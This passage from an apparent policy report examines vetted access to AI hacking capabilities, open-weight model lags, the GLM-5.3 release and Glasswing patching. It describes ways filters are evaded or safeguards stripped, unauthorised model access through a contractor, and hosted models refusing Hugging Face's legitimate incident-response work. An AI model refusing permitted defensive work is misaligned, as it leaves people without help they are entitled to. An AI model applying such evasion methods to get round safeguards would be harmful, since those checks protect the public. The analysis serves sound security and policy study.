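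The firm must then attest to its security. Its staff must use company accounts, devices the firm controls and logins that resist *phishing*, in which a criminal tricks someone into entering a password on a fake site. The firm also confirms that it has done background checks on its staff.

If Anthropic approves the application, the administrator gives access only to members of the team it names. If the firm exceeds its limit of 75 users, all its users lose access until it is back within the limit. The filters now let the testers write exploits and attack systems they have permission to test. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* notes that the filters still block some actions, such as deploying ransomware. Anthropic also prohibits extortion, election interference and mass destruction of data in every tier.

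This approval covers only the firm's own systems and independent research. The firm needs a second approval to work for clients. Its clients may then receive finished reports that its staff have checked, but may not question the model or see its raw answers. Without this rule, anyone could get around the vetting by hiring an approved firm.

Anthropic normally keeps records of what approved users do so that it can look for misuse. Some organisations are exempt from this record-keeping, which protects their secrets but makes misuse harder to investigate. OpenAI faces the same trade-off and warned in April that it might limit its more permissive models where it couldn't see how customers used them.

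Both companies also try to stop outsiders from taking over approved accounts. Since September, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak members to log in with a hardware security key, a small device that a thief would have to steal. On Anthropic's lowest tier, *API keys* (the codes that let a customer's software use the model) expire within seven days, so a stolen key soon stops working.

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days with stronger evidence. This is fair to honest firms that left something out, but it also lets dishonest applicants improve a false story.

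### Fifty attempts at an attack

Anthropic tested whether its tiers worked as designed using CyScenarioBench, a set of ten challenges in which a model has to plan and carry out a hacking operation in several stages. Claude Opus 5.5 tried each challenge five times under each set of filters. The results come from Help Net Security's report:

| Access | Attempts blocked | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
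| No verification | 50 of 50 | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

The 34 successes show that the model could often complete these operations, so the filters were restricting a real ability. For unverified users, the filters stopped every attempt at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they stopped 46 attempts, possibly after the model had done some useful work.

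The four successes in the lowest tier are harder to interpret because Anthropic intends this tier for defence. Individuals can apply for it and expect a decision in two days. The filters may have been right to allow the four operations if a defender might reasonably carry them out. Otherwise, about one attack in 12 got through.

Although the filters blocked all 50 attempts, their true failure rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent, even if the attempts were independent. Five attempts at the same challenge are probably not independent, so the rate is less certain still. An attacker might also disguise the task or split it into harmless-looking pieces, so testing the filters against such evasion would better measure how well they stop determined criminals.

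The test also did not check whether Anthropic verifies the right people. The Red Team filters would have let through the same 50 attempts from a criminal who won approval with a convincing application. The test did not measure how often the filters block legitimate work either. Anthropic acknowledges that approved users may still have some permitted requests refused.

### Strangers on launch day

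A provider has to trust more people than the customers it vets. On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg relied on documents and one anonymous source. The group supported its account with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026).

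*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's finding that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used this person's access, along with details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had earlier taken from the AI training company Mercor, to guess where to find the model online. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks.

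Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's systems. According to The Next Web, the company had no evidence of any effect beyond those systems. The details about the contractor's role, the guess and the group's harmless use of the model all come from Bloomberg's reporting. Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation.

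David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought such a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. The formula for the chance of at least one bad user supports his view. If 3,000 people have access and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one does is about 95 per cent. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance, the overall chance is still 26 per cent. Lindner also said that China must already have breached the model. He offered no evidence, although a state's hackers would presumably be at least as capable as a group of hobbyists.

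In this case, however, the reported weak point was a supplier, not one of the approved companies. Better vetting of Glasswing's members would not have helped. Limits on users and devices within each customer's organisation would have helped only if Anthropic had applied similar rules to its contractors.

Hosting the model still made the breach less serious than the LLaMA leak. According to Bloomberg, the group used the model, but nobody has reported that it obtained the weights. Anthropic could therefore end the group's access once it learned of the breach. But a provider can only cut off intruders it has noticed, and if Bloomberg is right, this group used the model for two weeks before the story appeared.

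### Why biology is different

Anthropic's new tiers loosen only the filters on hacking. Its safeguards on biological research still apply to everyone in the Cyber Verification Program, so a firm that Anthropic trusts to attack a power company's network under contract gets no extra help with biological viruses.

Some vetted access to biological capabilities exists. In 2025 OpenAI announced that it would offer a less restricted version of GPT-5 to certain vetted customers in biodefence and the life sciences. The committee that decides who may see the data on disguised toxins also gives scientists an existing model for sharing the most sensitive material.

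Providers have good reason to be more cautious with biology than with hacking. A penetration tester can show that the owner of a system has agreed to the attack, but nobody can consent on behalf of everyone a new virus might infect. Software companies can often repair a flaw within days, while a vaccine takes months at best. And a person approved by mistake could do far more harm with a contagious germ than with most hacking tools.

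Developers can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data for Evo 2, a DNA model it published in 2025. This also made the model less useful to people developing vaccines.

### Removing the capability itself

A developer could train one model on dangerous material for vetted users and another without it for everyone else. This would be safer than filtering a single model's answers, because someone who got around the second model's safeguards would find little dangerous knowledge in it. But training a leading model is extremely expensive, and the developer would have to train another for each further combination of capabilities it wanted to offer.

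Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose a cheaper method called GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. They add a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of a neural network. For an input *x*, the relevant part of the layer then computes

output = core(*x*) + *m*₁ × virology(*x*) + *m*₂ × cybersecurity(*x*) + …,

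where each *m* is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. When the network trains on a virology paper, the core and the virology module both process the text. Training always adjusts the virology module, but adjusts the core only some of the time, so much of the specialist knowledge collects in the module. A provider could later switch that module on for an approved vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. Four modules allow 16 combinations from a single training run.

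The researchers measure how much a model knows about a subject by comparing it with an ordinary model trained on everything. They find the point in the ordinary model's training when it predicted text on that subject equally well. A score of 0.6 means the tested model does as well as the ordinary one did after 60 per cent of its training.

The first test of GRAM used children's stories and a network of 26 million parameters. GRAM scored 0.95 on average on the story topics whose modules were on, compared with 0.96 for separate models trained on selected data. On one topic whose module was off, GRAM scored 0.61 and the separate model 0.65. These last two scores are well above zero because much of what helps predict one kind of story also helps predict another.

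The next model had 800 million parameters and four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. GRAM performed about as well as five separately trained models, with a fifth as much training. The researchers also retrained the models on about half a million *tokens*, or pieces of words, from the missing subjects, as an attacker might. GRAM resisted this about as well as models that had never seen the material, and much better than a model that had learned it and then been trained to forget it.

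GRAM did best when the researchers labelled only half the training data by subject, as might happen with the large, untidy datasets companies use. It scored 0.60 on the subjects it was meant to lack, while models trained on filtered data scored 0.85 because they had learned from the unlabelled dangerous texts. When all the data was labelled, a simpler method that adds a small adapter for each subject after the main training worked about as well as GRAM.

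The team then tested models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that performance on the removed subjects fell further behind as the models grew. This is encouraging, but the largest model was far smaller than leading commercial ones, and the team trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion parameters and above. The team measured how well the models predicted text, which is only an indirect sign of whether they could help someone make a virus or break into a bank. It also did not test the effect of further training a model as an assistant, which might weaken the separation.

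Some dangerous capabilities may be impossible to separate from useful ones. Understanding vaccines well requires knowing a good deal about viruses, and writing secure software requires knowing how attackers break it. Even if GRAM worked perfectly, the provider would still have to decide which users get which modules, and anyone who stole the full set of weights would get every module.

### Accountability before character

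The current programmes check accountability and purpose more than character. Applicants mostly submit information about their identity, their competence and their permission to do the work. The closest the programmes come to examining character is the background check for the higher tiers, which Anthropic leaves to the applicant's employer. OpenAI takes this approach partly on principle. It wants clear and objective criteria that it can increasingly automate, and says it is neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves."

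This is a sensible choice because institutions are bad at predicting rare, serious crimes. It lets a company process thousands of applications without having to judge each applicant's character, and it still deters people who fear getting caught. It gives less protection against someone with a real job, a good record and a hidden purpose. Harold Martin, the NSA contractor who took secret files home, could probably have qualified for an approved red team.

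## How long does a restriction on an AI capability last?

Anthropic and OpenAI decide who may use their models, but they can't control what other developers build or publish. Vetting therefore gives approved users only a *head start*, the time between when they get a capability and when everyone else can get an equal one. For hacking, estimates made in 2026 suggest a head start of about four to seven months.

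### How a capability gets out

Another developer may build the same capability. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared the same month. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* counts both among the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI, which published the paper, has seen since testing began in 2023. In June the Beijing company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) published GLM-5.2, which was then the best open-weight model at hacking. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later found that Kimi K3, from a different Chinese company, was better.

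Announcing a capability also helps rivals, because they learn that the work can succeed. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment had the same advantage over Los Alamos. According to Lawfare, the Chinese company DeepSeek roughly matched OpenAI's reasoning model o1 within months. DeepSeek had reproduced a general skill, which posed little specific danger, but a rival could copy a more dangerous skill just as quickly.

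A developer can also learn from a stronger model by *distillation*, which means sending it a large number of requests and training another model to produce similar answers. A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that models distilled without permission don't match the full performance of the original, although they can look comparable on some benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. The security blog dualuse disputes this. In its own test, GLM-5.1, which Z.ai allegedly distilled from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was better than Opus 4.6 at finding and exploiting flaws that the testers already knew about. This is weak evidence that copies can overtake originals, because it is one private test of a model whose origin is in dispute.

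Vetting probably slows distillation, because rivals who are denied access can't train on the model's answers. It should also make the weights harder to steal, if fewer people and computers handle them. A successful theft would end the head start at once, since the thief would have the model itself.

A developer that has a capability, however it acquired it, can give it to everyone by publishing the weights. As in the unilateralist's curse, a single developer can do this even if all the others decide against it.

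People can also get more out of models they already have. Toner warns that new techniques might suddenly make widely available models much better at hacking. The security firm Aisle claimed in June that its own AI agents were already outperforming Mythos in several tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). If Aisle is right, skilled people can still do a lot with other models when one is restricted.

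### Cheaper training

Even if nobody steals or publishes a model, training an equally capable one gets cheaper, because chips deliver more computing per dollar each year and developers find training methods that need less computing. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) describes two effects of this. More people can afford to train a model of a given ability (the *access effect*), and everyone can train a better model with the same budget (the *performance effect*). The biggest spenders therefore tend to discover new capabilities first and can stay ahead while older capabilities spread.

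Suppose a company spends $1 billion on training a model, and the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. These figures are invented:

| Years later | Cost of matching the original model | What $1 billion buys, compared with the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | 1 times as much |
| 1 | $333 million | 3 times |
| 2 | $111 million | 9 times |
| 3 | $37 million | 27 times |
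| 4 | $12 million | 81 times |

A group with $12 million can match the original model after four years. The company is still far ahead, but its lead doesn't help the victims if the original model was already good enough to attack a power grid. Toner distinguishes *frontier targets*, which concern whoever has the best model, from *fixed-capability targets*, which concern a particular ability wherever it appears. Preventing misuse is a fixed-capability target. She thinks something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later.

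Some people argue that defenders can always use the leader's newer model to protect against attacks made with an older one. Toner thinks this can work to some extent in some cases, but someone still has to put the defences in place.

A developer can also avoid repeating the most expensive stage of training by reusing a base model. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributed all the improvement to *post-training*, the training a model gets after learning from a large body of general text. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had the model practise security tasks in controlled environments. Any company with a good base model could try something similar.

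### How far behind are open-weight models?

Researchers usually estimate the lag by finding an older closed model that performs about as well as a new open-weight one and counting the months between their releases. The answer depends on what they test:

| Estimate | Open-weight model | Lag | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available | About 4 months | General ability |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | Short hacking tasks |
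| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months | Short hacking tasks |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months | Long attacks on simulated networks |
| CAISI, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months | Combined hacking benchmarks |

Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Its estimate is about general ability, so it does not show how quickly any particular dangerous skill spreads.

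AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which cover skills such as finding flaws and breaking codes. The hardest tasks would usually require an expert with at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 matched the best models released four months earlier at every level of difficulty.

The longer tests measure whether a model can carry out a whole attack. One requires 32 steps to take over a simulated company network, a task AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best hacking models even when it was new. AISI regards these results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. The simulated networks also have no defenders, so a model that succeeds there might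 fail against a well-protected company.

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. It warned that this didn't show whether open-weight models would also catch up with the large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It had made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

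CAISI tested GLM-5.2 separately and also found it similar in hacking ability to Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. In general ability, CAISI found it comparable to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older than GLM-5.2. A model can therefore be closer to the best models in hacking than in general ability. None of these tests shows how long a head start in biology would last, and AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its results.

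The open models were also much cheaper to run. AISI estimates that a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the same money, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for every one with Opus, which could make up for some of the difference in skill.

### GLM-5.3

The clearest test so far of a restricted capability began on 14 August 2026, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. The company warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Until then, according to Axios, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments. Less than five months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, Z.ai published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and alter them.

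*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that Z.ai's tiered access was a short preview for defenders, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic still require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai defended its approach on principle, arguing that developers of open-source software and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, and that a few companies with closed models should not control those tools. It had also trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests. Critics replied that such protections are harder to enforce once people can download and alter a model.

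Z.ai had some evidence that its model helped defenders. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals in Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the company and its partners used GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects, more than 1,000 of them medium or high risk. The model also scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, slightly above the 83.8 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos 5. Those figures come from Z.ai's own launch. A high CyberGym score also doesn't mean a model will find many new flaws. noze notes that when CyberGym's creators looked for new ones, manual checks of 759 crashes confirmed only nine flaws.

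On 29 September, Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3 in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote that Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start before malicious users had similar models, and that "those models have now arrived." On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working exploits for flaws in Google's Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 per cent of tasks, as Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Mythos Preview did so in 6 per cent and two other leading open-weight models in none, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking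 abilities*.

GLM-5.3 had a success rate of 12 per cent on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview 14 per cent. If the attempts were independent, two equally good models would differ by at least that much about half the time. An attacker can also try more than once. After ten independent attempts, GLM-5.3 would have a 73 per cent chance of at least one success, and Mythos Preview 77 per cent. In practice, some flaws are probably too hard for either model however often it tries, so repetition would help less than this.

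Anthropic also found that people could get around GLM-5.3's safeguards or remove them, while the same methods failed against Anthropic's own protected models. One reason is that nobody outside Anthropic has Claude's weights to alter. In one test, GLM-5.3 worked for a day with less than an hour of a researcher's attention, found unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into a working exploit.

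### Should anyone believe Anthropic?

Anthropic has an obvious interest in warning people about GLM-5.3, because it sells hosted models and free models that perform nearly as well threaten its business. Tom's Hardware notes that the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic recommended that governments test sufficiently capable models and that developers put safeguards around those with advanced hacking skills. The second recommendation would be far easier for Anthropic to follow than for companies that publish their weights.

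CAISI had reached a similar conclusion about GLM-5.3 twelve days earlier. It called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking and put it about four months behind the best American models, some of which were available only to vetted users. CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China, so it isn't neutral either, but it doesn't sell AI models. Its findings about GLM-5.2 had also agreed with AISI's.

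A third set of tests shows a larger gap. The testing company Irregular reported in October that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 long attack scenarios at least once, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In a separate assessment, GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten scenarios. The two tests differed, and Astra is newer than Mythos Preview, so the comparison doesn't contradict Anthropic's. It suggests, as AISI's tests do, that open models trail the best models by less in writing exploits than in running long operations.

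Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* also reports that Irregular tested GLM-5.3's ability to find flaws in open-source programs, and that code the model remembered from training contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined. Some high scores may therefore reflect memory more than a skill that would work on unfamiliar software. Anthropic's discovery of new browser flaws is better evidence of such a skill, although it comes from only one session.

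Critics also doubt that GLM-5.3 changes much. Tom's Hardware points out that altered versions of open models are common, and that running an altered copy of GLM-5.3 well takes an enormous amount of computing power. That should exclude many amateurs, but a criminal gang could rent the computers. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier rejects the premise that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, the restriction never held back as much as Anthropic believed, and the head start was shorter than the dates suggest.

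### What Glasswing's members found and fixed

Anthropic justifies the restriction by saying that it gave defenders time to repair important software. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners in Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Anthropic said that flaws were now being found faster than people could check, report and patch them.

Patching was slowest in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. The Cloud Security Alliance counts confirmed patches for 97 of the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects by that date. According to the account on longform.social, some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design the repairs and were already dealing with a flood of poor reports written by AI.

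The totals grew quickly after that. In October the broadcaster CNA reported that Glasswing's partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software had found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total were of high or critical severity. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports more than 9,300 patches. That is enough to fix about 7 per cent of the flaws, or more if some patches fixed several.

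The partners' figures came from a survey that only 33 organisations answered. Anthropic thinks the full total is at least five times higher. Glasswing had about 200 members by then, so this is roughly what the total would be if the others found as many flaws on average. But the organisations that found the most flaws may also have been the most willing to answer, in which case the estimate is too high.

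Outsiders can check only the open-source part, for which Anthropic publishes a ledger. VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, criticises the results in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counted 37,966 findings in the ledger, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed. Since early September, the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. Another 1,654 findings were duplicates, and Anthropic had withdrawn 419.

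| When | Flaws or findings | Patched | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 1,596 | 97 | Flaws reported to open-source projects |
| September | 26,153 | 202 | Anthropic's open-source findings |
| October | About 135,000 | More than 9,300 | Survey of partners and Anthropic's open-source scanning |
| November | 37,966 | 217 | Anthropic's open-source findings |

The September figures are from an earlier count by the same VulnCheck researcher, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026).

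The figure of 217 fixes out of 37,966 flaws is a misleading measure of Glasswing's results. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair flaws in their own products, and those repairs don't appear in the ledger. The ledger's total also probably includes many unverified findings, since Anthropic counted only 5,500 verified flaws from its open-source scanning. The 217 fixes are about 4 per cent of those verified flaws, which is still very few after seven months.

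The quality of the findings is also disputed. Anthropic says 94.2 per cent prove to be real, but the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of the 34 published reports about it did not describe vulnerabilities. Curl is only one project, so it may be unusual. According to Garrity, Claude itself rated the flaws' severity, which is another reason to be cautious about the figure of 33,000 serious ones. In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Poireault (2026) also describes human checking as the bottleneck.

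Even an accurate count of patches would not show how many attacks Glasswing prevented. Some of the patched flaws might have stayed hidden for years, while repairing a single flaw in a popular browser could protect millions of people. By 9 November VulnCheck knew of attackers exploiting only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. This could mean that the patches arrived in time, that attackers had no use for the other flaws, or that other attacks went unnoticed.

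### Are criminals using these models yet?

No confirmed attack using GLM-5.3 appears to have become public by mid-November 2026. This is somewhat reassuring, but the weights had been available for less than three months, and investigators may take longer than that to understand an attack.

Attacks with downloaded models are also harder to recognise. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* mentions two reports by Anthropic of criminals and spies using its models to run much of an attack. Anthropic could see this because Claude is a hosted model. Someone who runs GLM-5.3 on private computers sends no requests to Z.ai, and the victim may find no evidence of which model, if any, the attacker used.

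Saxe also doubts that criminals need a model as good as Mythos. Most criminal hacking involves many fairly ordinary tasks, such as breaking into networks and moving through them, and he thinks a private model at the level of GLM-5.2 could transform this work. If so, much of the danger arrived in June, and whether GLM-5.3 equals Mythos matters less than it seems. His argument is a forecast, and he has no count of attacks to support it.

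### Using the time

Delaying the spread of a capability lengthens Toner's adaptation buffer, but this helps only if people use the time to prepare. She adds that researchers could lengthen the buffer by getting better at predicting which dangerous capabilities are coming, so that people start preparing earlier.

How much protection a delay provides depends on how quickly people install the repairs. Suppose half the remaining unpatched machines receive a patch every *h* months. After a head start of *H* months, the share still exposed is 2^(−*H*/*h*), assuming that the patch was ready at the beginning. With a head start of five months, the results would be:

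| Half the remaining machines patched every | Still exposed after 5 months | Still exposed after 10 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3% | 0.1% |
| 3 months | 31% | 10% |
| 12 months | 75% | 56% |

A five-month head start would protect nearly all users of a browser that updates itself. It would do much less for hospital equipment or factory controls that people rarely update, and even doubling it would leave most of those machines exposed. Replacing old equipment or making updates automatic could help there more than restricting the model for longer.

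A published patch also creates a risk until everyone installs it, because attackers can study it to find the flaw. WannaCry exploited a flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. AI could shorten the time between a patch and an attack. According to Kumari, Anthropic gave a smaller version of GLM-5.3 public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and another known one, and the model combined the two flaws into a working exploit. This took the model eight hours, cost $20.40, and required 20 minutes of a researcher's attention.

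Patching is only one way to reduce the harm. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) divides preparations into those that avoid harmful use, defend against it and remedy its effects. For example, police could avoid an attack on a hospital's computers by arresting the gang planning it. The hospital could defend itself by patching its software, and backups would help it recover if the gang got in anyway. Backups also help after attacks that exploit previously undiscovered flaws, so they remain useful even if a restricted model reaches criminals sooner than expected.

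The paper describes adaptation as a repeated cycle in which society assesses a new risk, develops responses and puts them into practice. Glasswing sped up the assessment, since its members learned about thousands of flaws that few people had known about. But the number of maintainers available to develop responses did not grow at the same rate, and each batch of findings added to their backlog. Money for maintainers, or an AI tool that could produce reliable patches, might have made the same head start more useful.

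Biology is likely to need a much longer buffer. Toner's examples of preparations include better disease monitoring and factories that can quickly produce vaccines, and building these could take years. She argued in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because tests had shown that the capability was coming. If a restriction started only when such a model was finished, and lasted as long as the one on Mythos Preview did, it might end before any of the vaccine factories were built.

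## What do openness and restriction each cost?

While a company restricts a model to give defenders time, honest people outside its programme have to do without it, including some defenders. Publishing the weights would help these people immediately, but would help attackers just as quickly. People who work on AI have argued about this since at least 2015, and some have changed their minds.

### Many good users against a few bad ones

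OpenAI's founders announced it in December 2015 as a non-profit that would make its work available to everyone. The journalist Steven Levy asked two of them, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, whether this would empower someone like the film villain Dr. Evil. Altman replied that most people are good and together keep the bad ones in check, and he expected many AI systems to do the same. He was more worried about a single AI far more powerful than any other, because nothing could counteract it if it failed or if Dr. Evil got hold of it.

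The argument works where good users can block or repair the harm that bad users do. Thousands of people with good spam filters can make a spammer nearly harmless. They can do much less about someone who releases a contagious germ, unless they have a vaccine or can make one in time.

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) contains a similar argument against plans to license AI developers. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool such as a pen or a computer will never do harm, so Howard concluded that regulators could prevent misuse only by confining the public to a limited service like ChatGPT while a few companies kept the full model. Other people would then steal the model, bribe someone for it or train their own, and he thought training one cost about $100 million at the time. Stopping them from doing so would require surveillance of home computers, because people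 can link gaming chips over the internet. Howard preferred laws about how people use AI, with liability for harm and safety checks before anyone connects it to sensitive infrastructure.

Howard compared wide access to AI with the spread of education and the vote, which elites had also thought too dangerous for ordinary people. The comparison is a good reason to trust people in general, but a malicious voter can do very little harm because other people's votes automatically outweigh theirs. Wide access to AI stops an attack only if someone has used it to prepare a defence.

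### What people gain from open weights

On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had 235 signatories by early August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). The signatories argue that open-weight models let start-ups and universities build on advanced AI without training their own, put pressure on prices, and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They also accept that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them.

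Researchers who have a model's weights can examine what happens inside the network, retrain it, and repeat an experiment years later. Hosted models seldom allow this, and a provider may retire one before anyone has checked the results obtained with it.

The best recent evidence that open weights help defenders comes from the attack on Hugging Face. The company used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days, and this required submitting real attack commands to a model. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus and Fable models refused much of the work. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which also kept stolen passwords and other sensitive data from leaving its systems.

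Hugging Face added that this was no argument against safeguards on hosted models. Vetted access might also have solved the problem, if the company had obtained suitable permission before the attack. But a victim can't wait days for a decision, and there will always be some organisations that don't realise they need access until someone has broken in.

The companies' positions partly match their interests. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models to run, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models. But OpenAI and Google also signed the letter, so interest does not explain everything. Most signatories don't want every model to be open. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the world needed both open and closed models at the frontier (Fortune, 2026).

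### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

The blogger Scott Alexander answered OpenAI's founders within a week, in *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015). He imagined scientists in the 1920s who feared that one country would monopolise the atomic bomb. They invent a bomb that anyone can build from the parts of a Model T car, but that destroys half the world if the builder makes a mistake. To prevent a monopoly, they post the instructions to every household, and within a week a builder's mistake destroys half the world.

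Alexander thought Dr. Evil was the wrong person to worry about, because it would already be a great success if anybody could control a superhuman AI. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests each system until she is confident in it, and Dr. Amoral, who is faster because he skips the tests. Dr. Good's best hope is that the most talented researchers join her, but if she publishes what they discover, Dr. Amoral can use it before she has finished testing.

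Alexander's argument depended on AI going from fairly weak to superhuman too quickly for anyone to react, known as a *hard takeoff*, and on such a system being difficult to control. He accepted that if progress was slow and control was easy, openness would prevent one owner from gaining too much power. The disagreement was largely about how AI would develop, and neither side could settle it in 2015.

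Elizabeth Seger and colleagues made a more moderate case in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They acknowledged that open-source software had done a great deal of good, but thought that for some highly capable models, perhaps arriving soon, the risks of publishing the weights could outweigh the benefits. Volunteers who find a flaw in open-source software can fix it for everyone who updates, but an attacker who wants to keep a model's dangerous ability won't install an update that removes it. Seger and colleagues suggested other ways to get many of the benefits of openness, such as giving outside researchers controlled access and letting the public help decide how developers use their models.

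### How the arguments have aged

Alexander's post soon reached OpenAI. In a January 2016 email, quoted by Willison, co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed that publishing everything could help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware build an unsafe AI. He wrote that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". OpenAI now hosts its leading models and reserves its best hacking models for vetted customers, although it published two open-weight models in 2025.

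Alexander has moved in the other direction. He described himself as neutral in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published in Astral Codex Ten in August 2026. He had objected to openness in 2015 because he expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak and let anyone compete with the leading laboratories. But training turned out to require enormous computing power too, so most people who download a model can use it but can't build a better one. He also estimated that open models were about six months behind the best closed ones. If developers learned to control closed models but open ones were still dangerous, people would have those six months to prepare, with the closed models' help.

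He expects criminals to misuse open models, but thinks governments will react to the first serious attacks before worse ones follow. Attackers with AI would probably become twice as deadly before they became a thousand times as deadly. He notes that among the bioterrorism incidents Wikipedia lists, the median attack by a non-state group killed no one. An attack that killed two people might therefore be enough to make a government ban open weights.

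Alexander admits that bioterrorism may be too rare to provide such a warning. Suppose serious attempts occur on average once every five years, and AI takes one year to go from doubling an attack's effectiveness to multiplying it by a thousand. The chance of at least one attempt during that year is about 18 per cent. A ban would also come too late for models that people had already downloaded. An old model becomes less useful for hacking as companies repair their software, but it remains just as useful for making a germ that no vaccine protects against.

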